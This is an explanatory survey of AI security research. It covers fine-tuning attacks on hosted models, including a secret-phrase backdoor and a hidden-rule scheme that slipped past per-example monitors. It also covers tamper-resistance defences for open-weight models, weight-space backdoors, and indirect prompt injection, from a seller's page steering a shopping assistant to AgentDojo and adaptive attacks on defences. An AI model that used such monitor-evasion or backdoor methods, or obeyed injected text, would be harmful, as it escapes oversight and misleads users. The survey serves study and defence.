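Here the KL divergence, D, measures how far the copy's probabilities have moved from the original model's on prompts that the company chooses. If λ is zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. If λ is very large, the copy barely changes and the customer gets almost nothing from the training. Soligo and colleagues (2026) used a KL penalty to find ways of training a model on a narrow task without making it broadly misaligned. A company that runs the training can impose such a penalty on every customer, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

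After training, the company can test the copy before handing it over. Qi and colleagues showed how an attacker might pass such a test. They gave a copy a backdoor by training it to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. Without the phrase, the copy gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of the 330 instructions, not far above the original model's 1.8%. Adding the phrase raised the rate to 63.3%. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase would probably approve this copy.

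### Why screening one example at a time is not enough

Each of these disguises left traces that a better filter might catch. But Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford argued in February 2025 that no filter can prevent these attacks if it looks at only one exchange at a time. They based this on the fact that companies let customers send harmful text for harmless purposes, such as translating or classifying it, and that a model can usually reply to a message in several equally natural ways.

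Suppose a type of harmless request has k natural replies. The filter has to allow all of them, or it will block honest customers. An attacker can then train the model to choose among them by a hidden rule, so that each choice carries up to log₂k bits of information. A choice among four replies can carry two bits, which is enough to answer a multiple-choice question with four options. An honest customer might have produced any single exchange the filter checks, so the rule shows up only in the pattern across many exchanges.

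Davies and colleagues tested two versions of this idea on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. They fine-tuned the model on 345 multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright violation, each with its options in three orders, and the data passed OpenAI's screening. The models fine-tuned with each version correctly answered 98.4% of 61 new questions about explosives, compared with about 25% expected from guessing.

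The researchers also built two monitors of their own, which they considered stronger than OpenAI's screening. One looked for violations of OpenAI's rules and the other for anything suspicious. The table shows how many of the explosives questions each method got right without the monitors, and how many it got right without being blocked when both were running:

| Method | No monitors | Both monitors |
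|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule, first version | 98.4% | 96.7% |
| Hidden rule, second version | 98.4% | 82.0% |
| Halawi and colleagues' method, harmful text hidden in poetic phrases | 90.2% | 34.4% |
| Halawi and colleagues' method, harmful text in a substitution cipher | 62.3% | 16.4% |

Davies and colleagues attributed the drop in the second version's score to the monitor sometimes misinterpreting its instructions. A company couldn't solve the problem by banning all harmful text from training data. When the researchers trained only on everyday general-knowledge questions, the two versions still scored 96.7% and 78.7% with both monitors running.

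The argument is sound within its scope, but the experiments show a limited danger. They covered only multiple-choice questions, and getting longer answers this way would be slower and might make the model less accurate. The "correct" answers also came from models that the researchers had already jailbroken, so the same information was available by easier means. Davies and colleagues wrote that their attack was not the most practical one and did not increase the risk in the short term.

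The argument also does not rule out filters that examine many exchanges together. A company could check whether a customer's training file links certain questions to certain replies for no apparent reason. The researchers made this harder by assigning several replies to each answer option, and the smaller GPT-4o mini still learned the rule with nine replies per option. They did not build such a filter to test against, so it is unclear how well one would work.

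The other defences might not stop the attack either. Safety data teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but each request in this attack looks harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it. An audit that sends openly harmful instructions would probably find that the copy behaves much like the original. A penalty for drifting from the original might help more, because the hidden rule changes the probability of each reply, but only if the company applied the penalty to prompts like the attacker's.

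### The closure, step by step

In *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API*, an announcement from April 2024, OpenAI said that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with the service. It expected that the vast majority of organisations would eventually have customised models. Two years later it began to close the service, on a timetable that OpenAI published among its notices of retired models:

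| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never used the service can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| January 6, 2027 | Nobody can start a new training job |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions shut down, along with all copies that customers have trained from them |

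A fine-tuned copy lasts only as long as the model it came from. A customer who trains a copy of GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have about a week to use it. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) listed GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions among the models due to close on that earlier date.

OpenAI had already narrowed the choice of models before it announced the closure. In May 2026, a customer wrote in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only the GPT-4.1 models were available for fine-tuning on examples, and only o4-mini, a small reasoning model, for reinforcement fine-tuning. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, and training favours those that score well on a test the customer supplies.

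OpenAI explained the closure in its email to developers, though not in its timetable. According to Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, the email said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and that prompting was now cheaper and faster. OpenAI wrote, "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". In the thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one customer wondered whether the company was saving money, and another guessed that it was short of computing power.

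OpenAI's email, as Sawers quotes it, does not mention security. The company knew about the attacks because Qi and colleagues had shared their results before publishing, but it kept the service open for more than two and a half years afterwards and added newer models to it. Nothing on record shows that the research contributed to the decision to close it. If customers did need fine-tuning less, that alone could explain the closure, though demand had not disappeared. In February 2026 Microsoft extended support for fine-tuning GPT-4o for its existing customers. Its post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), states that hundreds of them had used fine-tuned versions of the two models.

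### Where customers can still fine-tune closed models

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service and sets its own dates for how long customers can fine-tune and use them. It expected to be the only company offering GPT-4o fine-tuning from April 2026. Under Microsoft's mid-2026 schedule, existing customers can fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 until at least April 2027 and use the resulting models until October 2027. New customers had to join by the end of March 2026 to fine-tune GPT-4o, so it is too late for a researcher to start now. In May 2026, Microsoft also began offering reinforcement fine-tuning for the newer GPT-5, with restricted access.

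Google has been expanding its fine-tuning service. On November 20, 2026, it made training on examples generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. That model is much more recent than any that OpenAI's customers can still train, though it is not one of Google's newest. Google Cloud also offers reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini in preview. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Amazon still offered fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude.

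These services don't all give an attacker the same capabilities. For reinforcement fine-tuning at Google, a customer supplies a program or another model that scores answers, so there may be no harmful example answers for a filter to find. Google would have to work out what the scoring rewards. Most defences from 2023 to 2025 were designed for customers who upload example answers.

In November 2026 Microsoft went further and announced a preview of Programmed Training, in which the customer writes the training program and Microsoft runs it on its own processors (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*). Qi and colleagues had assumed an attacker who controls the data but not the training method. If Microsoft offers Programmed Training for closed models, that assumption will understate what an attacker of those models can do. Microsoft could then no longer rely on adding safety data or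 a penalty unless it also limited what the customer's program could do.

### Which research outlasts the service

The closure permanently ends some experiments. Once GPT-3.5 Turbo is gone, nobody can repeat Qi and colleagues' attack on it through OpenAI, although anyone can still repeat their attack on Llama 2. From January, only Microsoft's existing customers will be able to check Davies and colleagues' results on GPT-4o, and Microsoft's screening may differ from OpenAI's. Measurements of how much harmful data OpenAI's filter let through are now mainly of historical interest.

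Most of the defences are still useful, because Google and Microsoft can screen examples, add safety data, penalise drift and test finished copies whenever they run the training themselves. Microsoft says its hosted service also covers some open-weight models, including Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B. The same defences can work on copies on Microsoft's servers, but an attacker could download the original weights and train them elsewhere, so screening protects more when the model is closed. Davies and colleagues' argument applies to any service that relies on checking one exchange at a time.

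If papers on hosted fine-tuning become rare in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the closure was the cause. Work on emergent misalignment had already spread to open-weight models in 2025, a year before OpenAI announced the closure, and researchers who want a closed target can move to Gemini. A shift from GPT to Gemini would be better evidence that research follows access than a drop in the total, because it would suggest that researchers still cared about this attacker and were choosing whichever closed model they could train.

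## Defences for open-weight models that anyone can retrain

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up every safeguard on its servers, including the controls that Google and Microsoft keep over hosted fine-tuning. It can supply a filter with the model, but anyone who runs the model can switch the filter off. The developer also can't monitor use, suspend an account or withdraw a dangerous version.

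Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with the larger GPT-OSS model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

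Any lasting safeguard therefore has to be in the weights, which the attacker can change. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can only hope to make this laborious. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to stop refusing requests, and modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

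Researchers who attacked image classifiers generally ruled out retraining, so even an attacker with the weights could change only the image. *Position*, a 2025 critique by Rando, Zhang and colleagues of security research on language models, explains that they did so because an attacker who could fine-tune the classifier would simply train it to be inaccurate. Retraining a downloaded copy would also achieve nothing, because a self-driving car would still be running the original. With a language model, the attacker wants the text it produces, and a private copy can produce that text. *Position* also argues that the resulting problem of building a model that nobody can fine-tune for harm is poorly defined.

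### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They assumed an attacker who has the weights but only enough computing power for perhaps 500 fine-tuning steps, each of which updates the weights once. They reasoned that an attacker with a large share of the computing power needed to build the model could train one without safeguards. They did not try to defend against jailbreaks.

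TAR was mainly meant to stop the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 from answering specialist questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It starts with an ordinary safeguard, which trains the model so that its internal activity on hazardous text looks like random noise. An attacker can easily undo this safeguard when it is used alone.

The defender then repeatedly attacks the model. In each round, the defender fine-tunes a copy on hazardous text for 64 steps and measures how much of the forbidden ability has returned. The defender then adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will recover less. After 750 rounds, the model is ready for release. The training looks for weights θ that minimise

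$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. The first loss is low if the attacked copy still does badly on hazardous text, and the second is low if the unattacked model still handles ordinary text well. The two λs set the balance between these goals. An exact calculation would have to trace how each change to θ affects all 64 steps of the attack, so TAR approximates by treating the attack as a fixed change added to the weights.

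How the defender measures an attack's failure also matters. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded wrong predictions, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding uncertainty instead made the attacked copy spread its probability across many possible next tokens, which eventually hindered the simulated attack from start to finish.

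They tested TAR with 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology version and 24 on each of the others, mostly of 500 steps. The score is accuracy on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about specialist knowledge that is related to weapons but not hazardous itself. Guessing would score 25%. The last column shows RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge:

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | RMU after attack, average |
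|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average. A second version, meant to preserve refusals, was much less effective. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded against it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3.

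Averaging results across attacks also makes a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can try several methods and keep the best result. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against LoRA, a form of retraining that uses less compute, and against some unusual training settings.

### Repeating the attacks

Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 fine-tuning attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then tested TAR with another team in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). They stayed within the limits that TAR's designers had set. They ran three of the original attacks on the biology version five times each, changing only the random choices made during training. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, the best result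 for each attack was above 60%, close to the accuracy of the model without a safeguard.

This is a serious weakness even if most runs fail, because an attacker with the weights can keep trying in private.

Qi and colleagues found the same problem in RepNoise, an earlier defence whose designers had always fed in the attacker's examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, at two of the training settings the most successful of five runs made the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one.

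Small deliberate changes to the attack worked more reliably than relying on luck. TAR seemed to hinder some attacks by making the first training updates so large that they damaged the model. Starting with smaller updates avoided this damage, and the attack then succeeded consistently. Training on harmless biology text also restored much of the lost accuracy, which suggests that TAR had blocked some ways of recovering the knowledge without removing it.

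One test needed no training at all. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's normal chat format, an early version of the TAR model scored above 45% instead of about 25%. TAR's designers had meanwhile corrected an error in their training data and released a second version, which did not have this weakness. But it often replied with nonsense to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it did worse on other tests:

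| Test | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with the corrected TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics problems | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming problems | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (lower is better) | 22.2% | 32.2% |

Qi and colleagues compared such defences to household safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe has withstood an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. They advised designers of defences to make equally narrow claims and test them thoroughly. The first version of the TAR paper had claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The revised version, which cites Qi and colleagues, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

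Even a well-tested claim that a defence resists fine-tuning covers only part of what someone with the weights can do. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to retrain it, because they can change its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources. A defender who stops only fine-tuning may just push attackers towards these methods.

### Leaving the knowledge out

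If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach the model that knowledge rather than recover it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by removing material related to biological weapons from a model's training data.

The researchers had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on relevant biology. A simple program then searched the training data and kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of the total. A small classifier could read the rest and decide which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. For the most heavily filtered model, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The filtered models did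 about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues trained these 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, then attacked them by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the key terms. The attack went through the documents twice, totalling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. That is 20 times TAR's usual 500 steps, although the two attacks are hard to compare because the number of examples in each step also varied.

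The filtered models still showed little of the missing knowledge afterwards. Earlier defences had consistently failed within several hundred training steps. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on dangerous material. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues also found a flaw in the biology part of WMDP, which TAR's designers had used. Always choosing the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Some of the accuracy that attackers regained against TAR may have been skill at multiple-choice tests, though Qi and colleagues' best results were well above 46%.

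Filtering did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right passage needs little help from a model. This argument is convincing when one passage contains the answer, but less so when the model has to find and combine many sources.

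It is also unclear whether 10,000 steps is a demanding test. The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely hazardous material might require rarer expertise. But their experiment gave the attacker fairly harmless substitute data, so it did not measure how much the difficulty of getting hazardous data would slow a real attacker.

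The experiment also used small models with no chat training, which were weaker than other open models of their size. Casper and colleagues, whose 2026 survey shares its two lead authors with *Deep Ignorance*, conclude that filtering works best for whole scientific fields. Filtering has done little to prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, which require no specialist knowledge. They leave open whether filtering could work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

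### OpenAI attacks its own model before releasing it

In August 2025 OpenAI used this threat model to help decide whether to publish GPT-OSS. That was unusual at the time. A month earlier, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for testing models without their safeguards, had reported no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers ran such tests comprehensively. Developers typically measured how often the released model refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of what it could do after someone retrained it.

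Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe OpenAI's tests of the larger GPT-OSS model. They assumed an expert attacker who could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. OpenAI therefore knew when it released the model that a capable attacker could remove its refusals, and it based the decision to release on what the model could do without them. The researchers also trained one version on biology with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

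OpenAI's researchers compared the retrained GPT-OSS with o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. For biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. The retrained GPT-OSS beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It also scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

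Training the model on hacking puzzles helped very little. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Many of the retrained model's failures came from managing time badly or misusing tools, which the extra training did not fix.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing GPT-OSS might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, and said that this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They probably overestimated how much GPT-OSS added, because they had not retrained the rival open models in the same way. But they acknowledged that their datasets were small and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. Because nobody can recall the weights, the estimate has to hold for attackers who use better methods years later. Outsiders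 can at least test the estimate with the same weights, but they lack OpenAI's private data and training tools.

The study also reports a less encouraging result for filtering. OpenAI had reused an existing filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet GPT-OSS did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in this way. This doesn't contradict the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who removed every document that their keyword search flagged. Halving some datasets may leave enough for a model to learn from.

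### Publishing the data and training code too

GPT-OSS is open-weight, but OpenAI did not publish its training data. Some developers publish the weights, all or most of the data, and the code that turns one into the other. Examples of these fully transparent models include OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Apertus from Switzerland. In October 2026 Zingg and colleagues examined what each part adds for attackers and defenders:

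| What the developer publishes | How it can help an attacker | How it can help a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining the model and using gradients to find attacks | Scanning for weaknesses and studying why attacks work |
| Training data | Finding languages that the safety training covers poorly | Searching for private information or leaked test questions |
| Training code | Designing harmful documents that get past the data filter | Checking how the developer selected the data and looking for malicious code |

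The help for attackers described in the last row matters because filtering training data is one of the few safeguards that still work after a developer releases the weights. Someone who knows how a filter works may be able to plant documents that pass through it and teach the model hidden behaviour. But other researchers can't check or improve a filter that its developers keep secret. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and models but, as a precaution, withheld the documents the filter removed.

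Even with full transparency, a user can't confirm that the developer did what it described. With open-source software, anyone can rebuild a program from its code and compare the result with the released version. Retraining a large model costs far more, and because of random variation, a second run would almost certainly produce different weights. A user can test whether a supposedly filtered model knows dangerous biology, but can't prove that its weights came from the published data.

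Publishing a model can also help defenders find a weakness without enabling them to fix it. Zingg and colleagues note that quick repairs such as further fine-tuning are unreliable and retraining from scratch is expensive. Even a good repair may protect nobody from misuse, because someone using a model to plan an attack has no reason to install a safer version. People who update their software protect themselves, but the victims of such an attack may never have used the model.

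### When someone else has changed the weights

In another kind of attack, the victim is the person who downloads the model. An attacker alters a published model and presents it as the original. The altered file, or checkpoint, behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, studied such changes in 18 models. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, changing about 0.0002% of the parameters, or a few thousand numbers, made a trigger produce a chosen word. The change took less than six minutes. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's predictions were almost identical to the original's, but eight prompts are too few to show that it behaved normally in general. Some other models were harder to alter. Tanveer also got models to produce text formatted as a command to another program, but did not test whether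 any program would carry it out.

Comparing a model file's digital fingerprint with the one published by the original developer would reveal whether the file had been altered. This check fails if the attacker supplies the fingerprint, because it would match the altered file. Even a genuine fingerprint shows only where a model came from and doesn't reveal how it behaves.

Tanveer built a scanner that can look for signs of tampering without the original file. It labelled four of five altered models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also labelled all 17 clean models as suspicious. It could therefore help an investigator who already suspected a model, but it could not certify a model as safe. TAR and data filtering don't address this attack, because they are designed to stop the person running the model from misusing it.

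### Defending one model when others have no defence

One objection to all this work is that attackers can download a different model, and the GPT-OSS study supports it. On most of the study's biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as GPT-OSS did before retraining, so even a perfect safeguard on GPT-OSS would have done little to limit attackers.

However, a safeguard could matter a great deal on a model with a dangerous capability that no other open-weight model has. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, and developers of closed models have reported approaching dangerous levels of capability. The first open-weight model to reach such a level would have no undefended equivalent, so a lasting safeguard would deny attackers that capability until another developer released a comparable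 model without a safeguard. The delay might be only months, but governments and companies could use it to prepare.

Developers therefore also cannot judge each release only by what it adds to existing models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single one made a large difference. If each developer leaves its model undefended because the previous one was, the next developer will have the same reason to do so.

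Better defences would help some people regardless of which models attackers can download. A defence that stops harmless fine-tuning from weakening refusals is useful even if an expert could defeat it. Filtering dangerous material out of training data could also protect closed models, because a jailbreak that got past the model's refusals would extract much less. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could then give the missing information only to trusted users, through a database that the model searches for them.

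## Browsing, tools and the rise of prompt injection research

The attackers in the earlier cases all interacted with the model directly, by querying it, retraining it or altering its weights. In early 2023 companies began connecting chatbots to web search, email and other tools, which allowed attackers to work indirectly, by writing a web page, an email or a code comment and waiting for someone else's AI system to read it.

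Prompt injection means getting a model to treat an attacker's text as instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the text arrives in outside material such as a web page. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking. An injected instruction may ask for something that no safety policy forbids, such as recommending a particular kettle.

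### How a web page can steer a shopping assistant

Suppose a user asks a shopping assistant to find a good kettle for under $50.

1. The assistant's software sends the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, including web search.
2. The model asks for a search, and the software fetches product pages from three sellers.
3. One seller's page includes a sentence telling AI assistants to recommend its kettle above the others.
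4. The software adds the text of all three pages to the model's input.
5. The model follows the seller's sentence and recommends that kettle. To the user, it looks like an ordinary recommendation.

The fourth step makes the attack possible. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the sellers' pages as one sequence of tokens. Language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo*.

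The seller needed no account, no queries and no knowledge of which model the assistant used. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that such an attacker needs no access to the user's conversation with the system, only the ability to place content where the system will find it. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is the victim here and gets bad advice.

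The damage from prompt injection depends on what the system can do. An assistant that only gives advice can mislead its user, but one that can also place orders or read email could spend money or leak messages. Researchers use the term "agent" for a model that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps.

### Demonstrations before and after Bing Chat

Prompt injection is older than these products. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that a user could get GPT-3 to ignore its previous instructions, and the programmer Simon Willison called such attacks "prompt injection" on his blog. Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published a paper on them in November. In these direct attacks, the attacker was the person using the application.

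Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which could search the web, on February 7, 2023. An accidental example of indirect prompt injection soon followed. A user had written a post criticizing Bing Chat, and when someone asked the chatbot to look that user up, it retrieved the post and its replies became hostile towards the post's author.

*More than you've asked for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described this incident later the same month and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". In March, OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to other companies' services. The final version of the paper, retitled *Not what you've signed up for*, followed in May.

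The first version relied mainly on mock applications, because the researchers did not have access to a wide range of real products. They gave a GPT-3 model imitation tools for searching the web, reading an address book and sending email, and supplied all the content themselves. They also tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, and showed that text in one open file could change its suggestions in another, though this worked much less well in larger programs.

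By May the researchers had also tested Bing Chat. They opened local files in Microsoft's Edge browser, where the chatbot could read them from a sidebar. Instructions hidden in the files made it deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize and insert undisclosed advertising into its answers. The researchers could not test ChatGPT's plugins or Microsoft 365 Copilot because they had no access.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but gave no success rates. They reported that their instructions often worked on the first attempt, but could not guarantee that anyone else could repeat the results on Bing Chat. They told OpenAI and Microsoft what they had found.

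The order of events suggests that products were only part of the cause. People had already shown that text could override a model's instructions, and the mock applications needed only OpenAI's API and LangChain, an open-source library for connecting models to tools. But Greshake and colleagues said the attack mattered because companies planned to connect models to search and other services. A hidden instruction also harms nobody until a product reads it. Logprobs and hosted fine-tuning had given researchers access they needed for their experiments, whereas browsing mainly gave attackers a way to reach victims, and researchers could imitate it without using the product.

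### AgentDojo's simulated accounts

Researchers needed success rates to compare attacks and defences, but real products were poorly suited to measuring them. An injection on a public page could affect strangers, which is why Greshake and colleagues had not put any on public pages. A company can also change its product at any time, and outsiders can't remove its defences to see how much each one helps.

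Debenedetti and colleagues therefore built AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications filled with invented emails, appointments and bank transactions. A real language model works in them as an agent. Each test pairs something the user wants, such as paying a bill, with something the attacker wants, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. The attacker's text appears in material the agent will read while doing the user's task. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 tests:

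| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack, a team messaging service | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

AgentDojo has three main measures. Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 tests in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those tests in which it does what the attacker wanted. Researchers need all three because an agent that did nothing would never obey an attacker but would complete no user tasks.

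Ordinary code evaluates the results, for example by checking whether money has left the simulated account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

In 2024, even the best model completed less than 66% of the tasks without an attack. Against GPT-4o, a general-purpose injection succeeded in 45.8% of tests. Addressing the user and the model by their correct names raised the rate only to 47.7%, but using a wrong name cut it to about 23%. An attacker who didn't know the names could therefore leave them out and succeed almost as often as one who did.

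Researchers still use AgentDojo, which had over 900 combinations of tasks and attacks by June 2026 (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, adds shopping and longer tasks. It also includes outside instructions that the agent should follow (*StepGuard*, 2026), so an agent can't pass by ignoring them all.

### Training the model or restricting the system

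One of the two main kinds of defence against injection trains the model to ignore instructions in outside material. One method, the instruction hierarchy, teaches it to put the developer's instructions first, then the user's, and text from tools last. Two others, StruQ and SecAlign, use reserved markers to separate instructions from data and train the model to follow only the instructions. After such training, the shopping assistant should read the seller's sentence as part of the page and not act on it, although nothing outside the model enforces this.

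A system-level defence limits what a model can do if it is fooled. AgentDojo's tool filter is a simple example. Before the agent reads any outside material, it chooses the tools it needs for the user's task, and the software withholds the rest. An agent that has to summarise emails can read them but not send any. This lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%.

The filter doesn't help when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, which was the case in 17% of the tests. It also fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need.

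CaMeL, a more elaborate design, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other reads outside material but cannot choose any tools, and the software tracks where each piece of information came from. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *From Models to Services* that the protection from this kind of design doesn't depend on whether the model resists injection. But the agent is less flexible. A user couldn't ask it to do whatever a landlord requests in an email, because the steps would depend on untrusted text.

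In the kettle example, a system-level defence could stop the seller's page from making the assistant buy something or send an email. It would probably not stop the page from influencing the recommendation, because the assistant has to read sellers' pages to do its job. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a similar case in which a hotel's listing contains an instruction to choose that hotel. A system-level defence is therefore more useful against unauthorised actions than against biased advice, which only the model's judgement or a separate check on the answer could catch.

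### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Many designers tested their defences against fixed lists of known injections. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

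This is strong evidence that the original tests were too easy. It is weaker evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed large amounts of computing power and, in some settings, access to the model's internals. They also followed each defence's original test procedure, so their results can't be used to rank the defences. Researchers had learned the need for adaptive attacks from work on image classifiers years earlier, but Nasr and colleagues argue that the lesson was forgotten when the field turned to language models.

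System-level defences have done better. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with adaptive attacks. Five of them had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near its minimum on an agent using GPT-4o mini. The adaptive attacks raised the success rate against four of these, but not against Progent, a system-level defence that checks each tool call against a set of permissions. Progent's designers had reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks.

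*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar divide in a test of whether attackers could make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But the developer knew exactly which secrets to look for, and a check for unwanted payments or unfair product recommendations is much harder to write.

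Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

Attacks also still work on recent systems. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested an automated attacker on 80 AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had also used. The attacker succeeded in six with a budget of 25 queries, while an existing attack tool succeeded in two. The attacker's 7.5% success rate is far below 90%, but the two studies gave their attackers different budgets and targets, so the difference doesn't measure how much defences have improved.

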